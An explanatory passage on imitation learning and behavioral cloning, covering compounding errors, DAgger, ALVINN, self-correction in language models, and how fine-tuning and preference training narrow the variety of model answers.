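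In these experiments, the instruction specifies the task, and the difficulty is carrying it out. Repeating the same five demonstrations adds no new positions or movements to learn from, so Zhu and colleagues create new examples by taking the approach to an object from a common task and substituting the object from a rare one. A rare action within a common task is a different problem. The drawer robot can easily hold still, and every demonstration may include the pause, but the policy has to learn when to start and end it. An emergency procedure that people almost never perform could involve both problems.

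### Recording more than one answer

An ordinary demonstration contains only what one person did at each moment. In *CrowdMAPS*, Song, Chandirasekar and colleagues (2026) ask other people what else the robot could have done. After an expert records a task on a real robot, people use a website to view a 3D reconstruction of selected moments, such as the start of a grasp, and move a virtual gripper to another suitable position. The robot never carries out these alternatives.

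Most of the 47 participants had no experience with robot arms. Across five tasks, going from one action per selected moment to ten raised average success from 38.7% to 74.2%. Ten actions made by randomly varying the recorded one gave only 43.3%, so the benefit came from human judgment and not just from more labels. When the task was to sort two cubes, which the robot could pick up in either order, success with 50 demonstrations rose from 36% to 92%.

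Song and colleagues also tested policies that predict whole movements. On all five tasks, adding the data with ten actions per moment produced a higher score than adding more expert demonstrations, with about the same robot time. But reaching the same performance took about 1.5 times as much human time with the ten-action data.

Collecting several answers could help preserve protective actions. If 5% of people would pause in a given situation, a single demonstration has a 5% chance of including the pause, but ten independent answers have a 40% chance of including at least one. *CrowdMAPS* is not set up to collect protective actions. Participants can submit only the gripper's position, its angle, and whether it should be open or closed, so they cannot propose asking for help. Researchers also reject alternatives that depart from the strategy in the original recording, because the training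 data would not include what happens next.

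## Why corrections are rare in demonstrations and rarer in the model

Collecting several answers for each recorded moment still misses most corrections, because a correction only follows an error. Skilled demonstrators make few errors and usually catch them early. Suppose a driver drifts noticeably off course once in every 1,000 frames and a clone does so once in every 100. The clone has to recover ten times as often as the driver, and often from further off course than in any recorded frame. Hiring a better driver makes this worse, because the recordings contain even fewer recoveries.

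A model can also fail to correct itself after training on plenty of corrections, in which case adding more of them may do nothing.

### Artificial errors for ALVINN

Researchers encountered the shortage of corrections as soon as they tried to clone a human driver. The first version of ALVINN, a small neural network that steered a converted Chevrolet van at Carnegie Mellon University, learned from 1,200 artificial images of roads. Before training it on a person's driving, Pomerleau warned in *ALVINN* (1989) that the network would need examples of returning to the center of the road after a mistake, as well as examples of accurate driving.

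In *Rapidly Adapting Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation*, Pomerleau describes a later version that learned in about five minutes while a person drove at about 4 miles per hour. The network trained on each new camera image together with the driver's steering direction. The driver stayed in the middle of the road, so no image came from anywhere else. A long straight stretch could also make the network forget what it had learned about curves and always steer straight ahead. This frequent-action collapse could happen even if the drive included many curves, because the network trained mostly on recent images.

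Pomerleau's software supplied the missing recoveries by shifting and rotating each image to make 14 new ones, as if the van were up to 1.25 meters to one side or pointing up to 6 degrees off course. For each new image, it calculated the steering that would bring the van back to the point the driver had been heading for. The network could then learn to recover without the driver having to swerve on purpose.

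To keep examples of curves, the software stored 200 examples in a buffer. Each cycle added 15 new examples and removed 15 old ones with similar steering directions, so images of straight road mostly replaced other images of straight road. *Efficient Training of Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation* (Pomerleau, 1991) describes a different rule, which removed the ten examples with the lowest error and five at random. The driver sometimes steered wrongly for a moment, and the network could not learn those examples. Their error stayed high, so they would have accumulated without the random removals. Even with five random removals per cycle, a bad example would last about 40 cycles on average, and training took only about 50. Keeping the examples the network predicts badly therefore preserves the driver's mistakes along with the rare corrections.

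With these methods, the van drove on several kinds of road at up to 20 miles per hour, its top speed, but it still had trouble with misleading cues. After training on a dirt road with a ditch on the right, one network made the van swerve from side to side when it drove the other way, with the ditch on the left.

Shifting images works because simple geometry determines what the camera would have recorded if the car had drifted and how to steer back. There is no equally simple way to turn a recording of good braking into one of late braking, because the other drivers would have reacted differently.

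### How errors add up over a run

Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, proved a general version of the earlier estimate that a clone's errors can grow with the square of a run's length. Let $\varepsilon$ be the share of the expert's situations in which the clone chooses a different action, and let each step of a $T$-step run cost between 0 and 1. If $J$ is the expected total cost of a run, then

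$$J(\text{clone})\le J(\text{expert})+T^2\varepsilon.$$

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, cite an example by Kääriäinen in which mistakes really do grow this way. A model predicts a sequence one item at a time. In training its input is the correct previous item, but in use its input is its own previous prediction. The expected number of mistakes is

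$$\frac{T}{2}-\frac{1-(1-2\varepsilon)^{T+1}}{4\varepsilon}+\frac12.$$

With $\varepsilon=0.001$, that is 4.7 mistakes in a run of 100 steps and 17.7 in a run of 200. If the same model were given the correct previous item at each step, it would make 0.1 and 0.2 mistakes.

The same paper introduced DAgger, in which an expert repeatedly labels the situations that the policy reaches. Under some assumptions, this reduces the extra cost to about $uT\varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ is the policy's error in those situations and $u$ is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert acts from then on.

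If the expert can recover from an error within a few steps, $u$ is small and the extra cost grows only in proportion to $T$. If the error is irreversible, $u$ can be as large as $T$, and the guarantee is no better than for ordinary cloning. DAgger can teach a car to return to its lane, but the guarantee is much weaker for a mistake like hitting a pedestrian.

Ross and colleagues tested DAgger on two games. In a kart-racing game with a human expert, ordinary clones kept falling off the track however many laps they trained on, because the laps were nearly all alike. After 15 rounds of DAgger, the kart no longer fell off. In *Super Mario Bros.*, the expert was a planning program that always jumped well before it reached an obstacle. The clone often got stuck against obstacles because the recordings contained no examples of getting past one from so close. The behavior resembles the inertia problem,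 but in that problem a common action outweighs a rare one, and here the rare action was missing entirely. More recordings of the same expert did not help, but DAgger collected examples from the positions where the clone got stuck.

Unlike the quadratic bound, the guarantee by Foster, Block and Misra does not depend on the length of a run. In the earlier example with 10,000 demonstrations, if the expert always acts the same way in the same situation, the clone departs from the expert in at most about one run in 300, whether a run has 100 steps or 1,000.

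Both results can be true because each demonstration is a whole run, so longer runs supply more examples and the error per step falls. With one departure in 300 runs of 1,000 steps each, $\varepsilon$ is about one in 300,000. The quadratic bound then allows an average of about 3.3 extra bad steps per run, the same average as if every step were bad in one run out of 300.

That guarantee holds only if the network can reproduce the expert exactly. Viano, Moulin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does On-Policy Interaction Help?*, study learners that can't. If such a learner can query the expert in the situations it reaches, it only needs to represent how much future reward each action leads to, which can be much simpler than the expert's full behavior. They prove that, in general, this simpler representation isn't enough for learners with only recordings. In their experiments, a method based on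 this idea beat both cloning and DAgger, most clearly when the learner's network was much smaller than the expert's. But such a policy is trained only to match the expert's total reward, so it could still drop a precaution that seldom changes that total.

### Letting people take over

In DAgger's original form, the expert gives the right action while the policy may still be in control. This is awkward for a person in a moving car, because turning the wheel has no effect while the policy is driving. Ahn, Kim and Park (2022), in *Vision-based Autonomous Driving for Unstructured Environments Using Imitation Learning*, used DAgger on a real car in parking lots by having the expert click on the point the car should head for. The network learned to predict these points, and a standard controller steered the car.

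In some recent projects, a person instead watches the policy and takes control when it goes wrong, and these corrections become training data. Yue and colleagues did this for their game-playing agent, although corrections made up less than 1% of their Open-P2P dataset. Guo and colleagues used a human operator's corrections to teach a robot to plug in a connector.

Expert takeovers add recoveries from the policy's own errors, which ordinary demonstrations lack. Taking over early also prevents one failure from filling the dataset. In the first rounds of DAgger, Mario often got stuck in the same place, which produced many nearly identical examples. Letting the expert choose some of the actions raised Mario's average distance slightly, from 2,980 to 3,030 on stages about 4,200 to 4,300 units long. Ross and colleagues suggest that more varied examples may explain this.

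However, by the time the rescue begins, the supervisor has already decided that the policy needs help. Suppose a car is heading for a wall and the supervisor takes the wheel one second before impact. The recording shows how to swerve close to a wall, but not the earlier moment when a careful driver would have slowed down. A policy trained only on the supervisor's actions may learn to rescue itself but not to ask for help. Developers could use the moment of takeover as an example of when to ask, though a slow supervisor would teach the policy to ask too late.

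### Finding the moments that matter

If developers knew where small errors do the most damage, they could collect corrections there or give those moments more weight in training. Ciftci, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Where Small Mistakes Matter*, measure this for robot arms. They first train an ordinary clone. A second network then learns, by reinforcement learning, to make the task fail by adding small disturbances to the clone's actions. Alongside it, a third network learns to estimate a value $F$ that rises as failure becomes more likely. If $a$ is the expert's action after observation $o$, and $b$ limits the size of the disturbance $\delta$, the criticality of that moment is

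$$C(o)=\max_{|\delta|\le b}F(o,a+\delta)-F(o,a).$$

When the robot picks up a hammer, criticality peaks just before the grasp, while the gripper is lining up with the handle. A small error there leads to a poor grip, and the hammer falls. Measuring criticality is different from giving more weight to moments when the demonstrator's action changes, because a robot arm changes what it is doing several times during a task, and only some of those changes are critical.

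Ciftci and colleagues then trained new clones with different weights on the recorded moments. These are the success rates over 100 simulated runs of each task:

| Moments with extra weight | Stack cubes | Turn faucet | Insert peg | Hammer nail | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 68% | 39% | 26% | 61% | 48.5% |
| Gripper close to the object | 4% | 4% | 0% | 0% | 2.0% |
| Small movements | 41% | 21% | 5% | 69% | 34.0% |
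| High criticality | 91% | 47% | 25% | 83% | 61.5% |

On average, the two simple rules did much worse than equal weights. On a real robot, weighting by criticality raised the number of successes in 25 runs from 14 to 19 at stacking cubes and from 14 to 22 at hanging up a roll of tape. Chance could easily explain the cube result, but less easily the tape result. Finding the critical moments took 50 practice runs for the cubes and 150 for the tape. With the same number of runs, a network that learned to correct the clone instead of disrupting it succeeded 60% of the time on the cubes and 4% on the tape. Ciftci and colleagues argue that disruption is easier to learn because far more actions ruin a task than rescue it.

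Performance on peg insertion did not improve, apparently because the ordinary clone's errors there were not concentrated at critical moments. Ciftci and colleagues also point out that weighting can't produce recoveries that the demonstrations never contained. Weighting would not have freed Mario, for example. The measure covers only small errors, and failing to brake at all is a large one. A moment could therefore have low criticality even if omitting a protective action there would be disastrous.

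### Errors in the user's text and in the model's own

People who write example answers for language models usually fix their mistakes before submitting them, so neither the mistake nor its repair appears in the training data. *Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) tested how a model trained on such data responds to an error in its own answer.

The test places the same error in one of two positions. In one version, the user's message contains a wrong statement, such as that 1 + 1 is 3. In the other, the model's own answer already contains it, and the model continues from there. The errors ranged from simple slips like this one to faulty steps in longer mathematical solutions. The self-correction blind spot is

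$$1-\frac{P(\text{correct final answer}\mid\text{error in the model's answer})}{P(\text{correct final answer}\mid\text{error in the user's message})}.$$

Across 14 open models without special training in long reasoning, the blind spot averaged 64.5%. With a blind spot of that size, a model that reached the right answer 80% of the time after a user's error would reach it only 28% of the time after the same error in its own text. Claude Sonnet 4 had a blind spot of 41.4%. These are older models, so the figures are weak evidence about the strongest models of late 2026.

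Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot by 89.3% on average without any training. "But" and "However" also helped, though less. The models therefore often knew enough to correct the error, and when they didn't correct it, it was usually because they never started to.

"Wait" works well here partly because the experimenter already knows the answer is wrong and, like the supervisor who takes the wheel, has decided when a correction is necessary. In ordinary use nobody knows in advance which answers are wrong, and adding the word to every answer might lead a model to abandon some correct ones.

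Tsui traces the blind spot to the training data by counting words that often introduce a correction, such as "Wait," "But" and "Hold on." In five ordinary fine-tuning datasets, the median example contained none. In two large datasets of answers written by reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, the medians were 30 and 170. The counts are crude, since "But" often has nothing to do with an error and longer answers have room for more of these words. Better evidence is that fine-tuning on 5,306 examples of errors followed by corrections reduced the blind spot by 76.0%. Since so few examples made such a difference, their absence was probably a large part of the problem.

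The planted errors make the effect look larger than it would be in normal use, because many are mistakes the model would not have made. Tsui also collected errors that models had made and left uncorrected in their own answers. When the same errors appeared in a user's message, the models caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of them. The models may not have known enough to catch the rest, in which case adding "Wait" would not help much.

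### Training a model to revise its answer

Training on examples of corrections does not always teach a model to correct itself. *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning* (2024), which introduced the SCoRe method, studied models that answer a question and then try to improve their answer. Fine-tuning on correction examples failed partly because the examples corrected different mistakes from the ones the model made, a problem called distribution shift. Pomerleau's van had a similar problem, because the recordings did not cover the positions it reached through its own errors.

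The other was behavior collapse, in which the model learned to give its best first answer and then change little or nothing, even though the data contained corrections. The copycat problem suggests why this habit is easy to learn. If a corrected solution has 200 words and 190 of them repeat the first attempt, a model that copies its first attempt predicts 95% of the words correctly without finding the error. Training on more examples of the same kind would reward copying just as much.

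Ordinary reinforcement learning had the same problem. A model rewarded for a correct final answer can earn that reward by repairing a wrong first answer, or by getting the first answer right and repeating it. As its first answers to the training problems improve, the model has less to gain from learning to repair them. The resulting model was strongly biased against changing its answer. SCoRe therefore trains in two stages and gives extra reward for progress between the first attempt and the second. The reward also has to count the first answer, because otherwise a model could earn more by starting with a worse one.

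Later reasoning models, many of them trained partly with rewards for answers that a program can check, provide some evidence that reinforcement learning can restore self-correction. When Tsui planted an error in the text of several reasoning models, the most common next word was one that often introduces a correction. Adding "Wait" to the answers of non-reasoning models narrowed the gap between them and the reasoning models. But a model can write "Wait" and then repeat its mistake, so the word alone does not show that the correction works. Rewards for right answers also do little to teach a model protective actions that do not improve the answer, such as pausing to ask whether the user wants the task done at all.

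Researchers still use imitation to train some models to correct their own mistakes. *Co-Evolving Policy and Reward for Code Generation* (2026) trains a model to repair its own failing programs using the error messages from tests. Training on the model's own mistakes reduces distribution shift, and the error messages give the model evidence that something is wrong. But the repair training is still supervised fine-tuning, and the paper interprets its results partly in terms of behavior collapse, which in code means making small, cautious edits that leave the real fault in place.

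## Why language models give the most typical answer

Pretraining, like supervised fine-tuning, is behavioral cloning on text. It is the first and longest stage of a language model's training, and it produces a base model, which predicts the next token (a word or part of a word). Answers sampled from a base model's probabilities are fairly varied, but the assistants that companies build from base models often give nearly the same answer every time. Most of this narrowing, called mode collapse, happens after pretraining.

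### Choosing the most probable word

Early language models repeated themselves for a simpler reason. In *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (2019), Holtzman, Buys and colleagues had GPT-2 Large, a base model, continue the openings of web pages. They generated 5,000 passages of up to 200 tokens under each of several rules for choosing the next token, and counted a passage as stuck if it ended with the same phrase at least three times in a row.

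| How the text was chosen | Passages stuck in a loop | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Written by people | 0.28% | 12.4 |
| Most probable token each time | 73.66% | 1.5 |
| Search for the most probable passage | 28.94% | 1.5 |
| Sampling from all tokens | 0.22% | 22.7 |
| Sampling from the top 95% of probability | 0.36% | 13.1 |

Perplexity measures how hard the text is for the model to predict. A value of 12 is like guessing among 12 equally likely tokens.

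The network was the same in every case, so the loops came from the rule for choosing tokens. Each repetition of a phrase made another repetition more probable, much as a car driven by a cloned policy tends to stay stopped once it has stopped. Human writing is less predictable than the most probable text, and Holtzman and colleagues suggest this is because people avoid stating the obvious.

Sampling from all tokens avoids loops but produces incoherent text, because the tens of thousands of unlikely tokens at each step together get too much probability. If 1% of sampled tokens are nonsense, 87% of 200-token passages contain at least one. Holtzman and colleagues therefore proposed nucleus sampling, which samples only from the smallest set of tokens whose combined probability reaches some total, such as 95%. *Closing the Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (Finlayson, Koller and colleagues,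 2023) later proved that discarding tokens below a probability threshold can guarantee that every sampled token could really occur there.

If more common tokens already add up to the program's 95% cutoff, the program never picks a token with a probability of 3%, even if people use it 3% of the time. "Wait," which can start a correction, might be such a token. The program would then remove a rare and useful action that the network had learned correctly.

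### Learning from a few teachers

Developers turn a base model into an assistant in stages, usually starting with supervised fine-tuning. Preference training then moves the model toward answers that people or other models rate higher, and reinforcement learning may follow, with rewards for answers that a program can check. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) measured variety after each stage for several versions of Olmo 3, an open model with 7 billion parameters. The study sampled 16 answers to each prompt on 15 tasks and scored how much the answers differed in meaning. The changes below are percentages of the base model's variety.

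| Version | Supervised fine-tuning | Preference training | Reinforcement learning | Variety kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasons before answering | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Answers directly | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| Reinforcement learning only | – | – | −7 | 93% |

The reasoning version lost most of its variety through imitation. This is consistent with the earlier result that log loss does not favor common actions, because all 2.3 million of its examples came from two other models whose answers varied little, and an accurate copy of them would vary little too. The direct version started from the fine-tuned reasoning version and then imitated 2.2 million examples from a wider range of sources, which restored about 40% of the lost variety. The two datasets also differed in other ways, so the number of sources may not explain the whole difference.

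Some of the lost variety consisted of wrong answers. The base model solved 56% of a set of grade-school math problems on a single try, and the finished reasoning model solved 93%. Karouzos and colleagues therefore measured variety again among correct answers only. In math, 57% to 64% of the loss remained, so over a third of it had come from removing wrong answers. Less than 10% of the loss remained on one programming test, compared with 83% on a test of following precise instructions.

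Stories have no wrong answers to remove, yet the finished models' stories were less varied than the base model's. Sixteen stories from the base model amounted to about 6.9 effectively different ones, compared with 2.6 for the finished models. A model acting as judge still preferred the finished models' stories in more than 97% of comparisons. Each comparison includes only one story from each model, so it can't show that the next 15 will be much the same.

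The stage at which variety disappears depends on the model. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) cites work in which supervised fine-tuning preserved variety and preference training reduced it. After preference training, for 40% to 79% of the questions in TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, all the answers to a given question had the same meaning. Agreement on a factual question can be good, so that figure alone does not establish harm. The chat format may also reduce variety. Yun, An and colleagues found in *The Price of Format* that the markers separating a user's text from the model's make answers to open-ended prompts more alike, even when sampling is more random.

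### How preference training favors typical answers

In the classic form of preference training, called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of answers, and a reward model learns to predict which one they will prefer. Reinforcement learning then trains the language model to produce answers with a high predicted reward.

In *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023) compared RLHF with supervised fine-tuning by sampling 16 summaries for each of 500 Reddit posts. After RLHF, summaries of the same post were much more alike in wording and meaning, though GPT-4 judged them better. The researchers found no meaningful difference in variety on a second task, following general instructions, possibly because their measures of variety suit short texts.

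A short derivation shows why this can happen. Let $p_{\text{ref}}(y)$ be the probability of answer $y$ before preference training, $r(y)$ its reward, and $\pi$ the new policy. Training maximizes

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[r(y)]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,p_{\text{ref}}),$$

where $\beta$ sets the penalty for moving away from the reference model. Now define

$$\pi^*(y)=\frac{p_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}}{Z},$$

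with $Z$ chosen so that the probabilities add up to 1. Substituting this into the objective turns it into

$$\beta\log Z-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*).$$

The first term does not depend on $\pi$, and the KL divergence is zero only when the two policies are equal, so the best policy is $\pi^*$.

If several answers have exactly the same reward, the factor $e^{r/\beta}$ is the same for all of them, and they keep their relative shares. But suppose raters also favor familiar text, so that

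$$r(y)=r_{\text{true}}(y)+\alpha\log p_{\text{ref}}(y).$$

Here $r_{\text{true}}$ is how good the answer really is, and $\alpha$ is the strength of the raters' preference for typical text. Since $e^{(\alpha/\beta)\log p}=p^{\alpha/\beta}$, the best policy becomes

$$\pi^*(y)\propto p_{\text{ref}}(y)^{1+\alpha/\beta}\,e^{r_{\text{true}}(y)/\beta}.$$

Suppose three equally good answers have shares of 60%, 30% and 10%, and $\alpha=2\beta$, so the power is 3. The cubed shares are 0.216, 0.027 and 0.001, which rescale to about 89%, 11% and 0.4%. The rarest answer now appears about once in 244 attempts instead of once in ten.

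Small differences in reward can come from split preferences among raters as well as from familiar text. Suppose two answers are equally common and 60% of raters prefer the first. In the standard model of such comparisons, the first answer's reward is higher by $\ln(0.6/0.4)$, or 0.41. With $\beta=0.1$, the odds of giving it rise by a factor of $e^{4.05}$, or about 58, so the policy gives it 98% of the time and gives the answer preferred by the other 40% of raters only 2% of the time.

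The penalty does little to prevent this because its KL divergence takes the two distributions in the opposite order from imitation. Imitation minimizes a KL divergence averaged over the demonstrators' actions, so a clone that gives zero probability to something they did has an infinite loss. The penalty is averaged over the new policy's own answers. If the policy drops an answer that had a 10% probability and keeps the others in proportion, the divergence is only $-\ln 0.9$, or about 0.105 nats. With $\beta=0.1$, a reward gain of 0.011 is enough to outweigh the penalty.

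### How strong is the preference for typical text?

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) presented the derivation with $\alpha$ in *Verbalized Sampling* and also tried to measure the preference. They took 6,874 pairs of answers from HelpSteer, a dataset in which people had rated answers for correctness and overall helpfulness. Both answers in each pair had the same prompt and the same correctness rating. The answer to which a base model assigned the higher probability tended to get a higher helpfulness rating. They estimated $\alpha$ at 0.57 ± 0.07 with one base model and 0.65 ± 0.07 with another.

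This is good evidence of a link between typical text and higher ratings, but two equally correct answers can differ in quality. If clearer answers are also easier to predict, some of the measured preference for typical text is a reasonable preference for clarity.

The size of the effect is also uncertain. Zhang and colleagues measured probability per token, while the formula uses the probability of the whole answer. If the rating depends on the average over a 100-token answer, the $\alpha$ in the formula should be 100 times smaller, about 0.006. With $\beta=0.05$, the value Kirk and colleagues used, and with rewards on the same scale as the ratings, the power would be only about 1.1. The power of 3 in the example is therefore not an estimate for real systems.

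Their measurements on a 70-billion-parameter model from the Tulu 3 family also point to more than one cause. On a poem-writing task, variety fell from 45.4% in the base model to 20.8% after supervised fine-tuning and 10.8% after preference training. More than two thirds of the drop happened before preference training.

Real training may also stop well short of the best policy in the formula. In theory, a larger $\beta$ should keep more of the reference model's variety, but when Kirk and colleagues increased it, both variety and performance fell. Karouzos and colleagues found the most variety in the versions of Olmo 3 whose only training beyond the base model was reinforcement learning, without the penalty that $\beta$ controls. Those versions had changed less in other ways too. They solved only 50% to 61% of the grade-school math problems, and their stories beat the base model's only about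 half the time.

Developers now often use language models as raters, which could strengthen the preference for typical text if models that write predictably also prefer predictable writing. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (2026) finds that post-training makes a model's writing more predictable but barely increases its preference for predictable writing when it acts as a judge.

### Asking for several answers

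If a model can still produce the answers that typical ones displace, a different prompt may elicit them. In verbalized sampling, Zhang and colleagues ask the model for several answers at once, such as five jokes about coffee, along with the probability of each, and then choose among them. The most typical response to such a request is a varied list, so even a model biased toward typical responses can produce variety.

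In creative writing, this method made answers 1.6 to 2.1 times as varied as direct requests did. After preference training, the Tulu model's answers kept about 67% of the base model's variety with this method, compared with 24% with direct requests. That result conflicts with Karouzos and colleagues' conclusion that changes at the time of use can't fix the problem alone. They had tested only whether switching off a model's written reasoning restored variety, and it did not.

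Asking for several answers may matter more than asking for their probabilities. When people rated pairs of jokes from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very dissimilar), the average was 1.83 for direct requests, 2.93 for a plain request for several jokes, and 3.01 for verbalized sampling. Adding probabilities raised the score more for poems, where the averages were 1.90, 2.07 and 2.39. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) compared the original prompt with one that simply asks for all the answers to a question. After 100 answers, GPT-4o had covered 93% of the possibilities with the simple prompt and 78% with the original. A small Llama model had covered 92% and 89%.

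### Do different models give the same answer?

Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, looked for similar answers, both from a single model and across different models. They collected 26,070 open-ended requests that people had made to a chatbot, chose 100, and sampled 50 answers to each from every model. The main results cover 25 models. They compared answers using a similarity score that is 1 for identical answers and usually between 0.1 and 0.2 for answers to unrelated requests.

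In 79% of cases, a single model's answers to the same request had an average similarity above 0.8. Answers from two different models had an average similarity of 0.71 to 0.82, depending on the pair. Two models from the same company wrote exactly the same motto for a page about success and wealth. Most of the 25 models' metaphors about time compared it to a river, and a smaller group compared it to a weaver.

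*How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) repeated the test with 15 newer models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. Of 750 answers, 80.5% compared time to a river, sometimes along with other things. The rest were spread across sculptors, pickpockets, weavers, fires and more than 30 other comparisons, although many of the rarest came from five models that often offered several metaphors to choose from. Time also drew some of the least varied answers of the 12 topics tested.

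Their more important criticism is that the baseline similarity score is already high, because two answers to the same request share a topic and a format even if their ideas differ. Among pairs that expressed different ideas, 20% to 32% scored above 0.8. The original pairs exceeded that score two to three times as often, so some sameness remains, but less than the raw scores indicate. Schaeffer and colleagues also found that changing the prompt reliably increased variety.

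Recent models also have strong preferences when they choose among given options. In *Evaluating Stochastic Collapse and Implicit Bias in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026), most models strongly favored an option marked "Only 1 left." Other preferences differed between models, so a model can repeat its own choices without agreeing with other models. Gemini 3.1 consistently favored clean, regular patterns, while Claude 4.6 mildly preferred slightly irregular ones.

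Jiang and colleagues did not collect human answers to their requests, so nobody knows how much less varied the models are than people on this test. Many people would probably compare time to a river too. Surveys allow a better comparison because thousands of people have already answered the same questions.

### Models that stand in for a population

Some researchers ask language models to answer surveys as if they were members of a given group, hoping to learn what people think without asking them. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (Skobelev, Fithian and Han, 2026) summarizes several studies in which the models' answers matched people's averages but varied too little. One of these studies found too little variation in 15 models across seven surveys.

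To measure this, they calculate the chance that two independent answers to the same question match. If $p(a)$ is the share of people who give answer $a$ and $q(a)$ is the model's probability of giving it, then

$$R=\frac{\sum_a q(a)^2}{\sum_a p(a)^2}$$

is 1 when the model's answers match each other as often as people's do, and higher when the model repeats itself more. For example, if people split 60 to 40 on a question, two of them agree 52% of the time. If the model gives the majority answer 95% of the time, two of its answers agree 90.5% of the time, and $R$ is 1.74.

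Skobelev and colleagues tested four models with 2 to 4 billion parameters on two American surveys and one international one. The prompt described a person by characteristics such as age, sex, education and region, and the model chose one of the listed answers. For three of the models, the median $R$ was between 1.6 and 2.9 on every survey, while the fourth started close to 1.

They then fine-tuned the models on real people's answers. Once the training data included about 3,000 answers, the median $R$ was within 10% of 1 for every model on every survey. Training on fewer answers could move $R$ further from 1. For the model that started close to 1, it rose to 2.22 on one survey before it fell back toward 1. On a set of programming problems, two of the models wrote more varied solutions than people did, and fine-tuning reduced their variety toward the human level.

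These results support the earlier algebra about log loss. Skobelev and colleagues compare the chance that two of the model's answers match with the chance that two people's answers match. They prove that these chances differ by at most the square root of the KL divergence from people's answers to the model's. A clone with a low enough loss therefore can't be much less varied than the people it copies. Supervised fine-tuning made Olmo 3 less varied when it copied two models, but made these survey models more varied when they copied a population.

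The measure is not very sensitive to rare answers, though. If 3% of people give an unusual answer and the model never gives it, $R$ is still only 1.06, which counts as well matched. $R$ is also exactly 1 if people split 60 to 40 between two answers and the model splits 40 to 60. A model could pass this test and still misrepresent a small minority, or never produce an action as rare as braking in the driving log.

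Prompting can help a model match the spread of human answers when few are available for fine-tuning. Zhang and colleagues had models play people being urged to donate to a charity. A prompting method called verbalized sampling brought the spread of donations closer to that of real participants. GPT-4.1 with verbalized sampling did about as well as a smaller model fine-tuned on 739 real conversations.

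### Preference training that keeps several answers

Several newer methods change preference training itself. *Direct Diversity Optimization for Diverse Successful Trajectories in Preference Post-Training* (2026) describes two that build on direct preference optimization, which trains a model on pairs of answers without a separate reward model. One selects varied answers as the preferred ones. The other records raters' near-ties as ties instead of picking an arbitrary winner. In the formula above, answers with equal rewards keep their relative shares, so recording ties removes one cause of narrowing.

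The paper's method is for agents that act in several steps. It compares different continuations from the same situation, labels each by whether it succeeded, and trains the model to keep more than one successful continuation. This protects a rare action only if someone has recorded it and the continuation containing it is labeled a success. If the agent stopped to check something, the continuation would count as a success only if the agent still finished the task.

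Karouzos and colleagues suggest using more varied teachers during supervised fine-tuning, but they expect this mainly to slow the loss of variety. Both of their main versions ended up with similar variety despite their different data. They think developers will probably need to change the training objective to preserve more of it, for example by reversing the order of the distributions in the KL penalty so that dropping an answer incurs a large penalty.

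### Narrow answers and ignored situations

Always taking the most probable action is one cause of collapse in language models, as it is in cloned drivers and game players. The loops in GPT-2's text also resemble the copycat problem.

But much of the narrowing in modern assistants comes from optimization after imitation, or from imitating models that had already been optimized this way. Correcting covariate shift or recording more of what the demonstrators observed would not address either cause. More human demonstrations might help, as the survey results suggest, but only if developers do not then narrow the model again with preference training.

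A narrow model may also respond well to its situation, unlike the driver that never brakes. Kirk and colleagues found that RLHF made summaries of different posts slightly more alike, but had a much larger effect on repeated summaries of the same post. The model had mostly settled on one way to summarize each post. The finished reasoning version of Olmo 3 was also far less varied than its base model, but it solved many more math problems, which requires responding to the details of each question.

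The two problems overlap when the situation requires a less typical answer. In the example with shares of 60%, 30% and 10%, suppose the 10% answer is a question about what the user meant. To stay as common relative to the 60% answer, the question needs a true reward that is higher by $\alpha\ln 6$, or about $1.8\alpha$. If raters prefer the question by less than that, preference training makes it rarer relative to the 60% answer, even though they think it is better. A larger preference makes it relatively more common.

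## When the most common action is better than the average person

Losing a rare action improves a clone if the action was a mistake. Suppose 40% of people find the right move in a chess position, and 20% choose each of three wrong moves. A clone that samples from these probabilities plays the right move 40% of the time, as people do. A clone that always plays the most common move is right every time, even though most people get the position wrong.

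Now suppose 90% of drivers roll through a stop sign. A clone that samples from the distribution of drivers' actions stops 10% of the time, while a clone that always takes the most common action never stops.

A high average accuracy can hide situations in which the most common action is wrong. Suppose there are ten equally frequent kinds of situation. People act correctly 80% of the time in nine of them, but only 10% of the time in the tenth. The average person is then right 73% of the time. A clone that takes the most common action is right 90% of the time, but always wrong in the tenth kind of situation. If that is where people need a protective action, the clone is less safe than the average person despite being more accurate.

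### When a clone can beat everyone it copied

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, studied how a clone can outperform every person in its training data. They first prove that sampling is not enough. If each of $k$ people is equally likely to have supplied the recorded action in any situation, the ideal clone's probabilities are the average of theirs. Its expected score is then

$$R(\text{clone})=\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}R(f_i),$$

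where $f_i$ is the policy of person $i$. An average can't exceed its highest term, so the clone can't beat the best person.

To do better, the program has to favor the more probable actions, usually by lowering a setting called the temperature, $\tau$. The usual formula raises each probability to the power $1/\tau$ and rescales the results to sum to 1. In the chess example, the probability of the right move rises from 40% at $\tau=1$ to 57% at $\tau=0.5$ and 84% at $\tau=0.25$. The program can beat the best person at a low enough temperature if and only if it would also do so by always taking the most common action.

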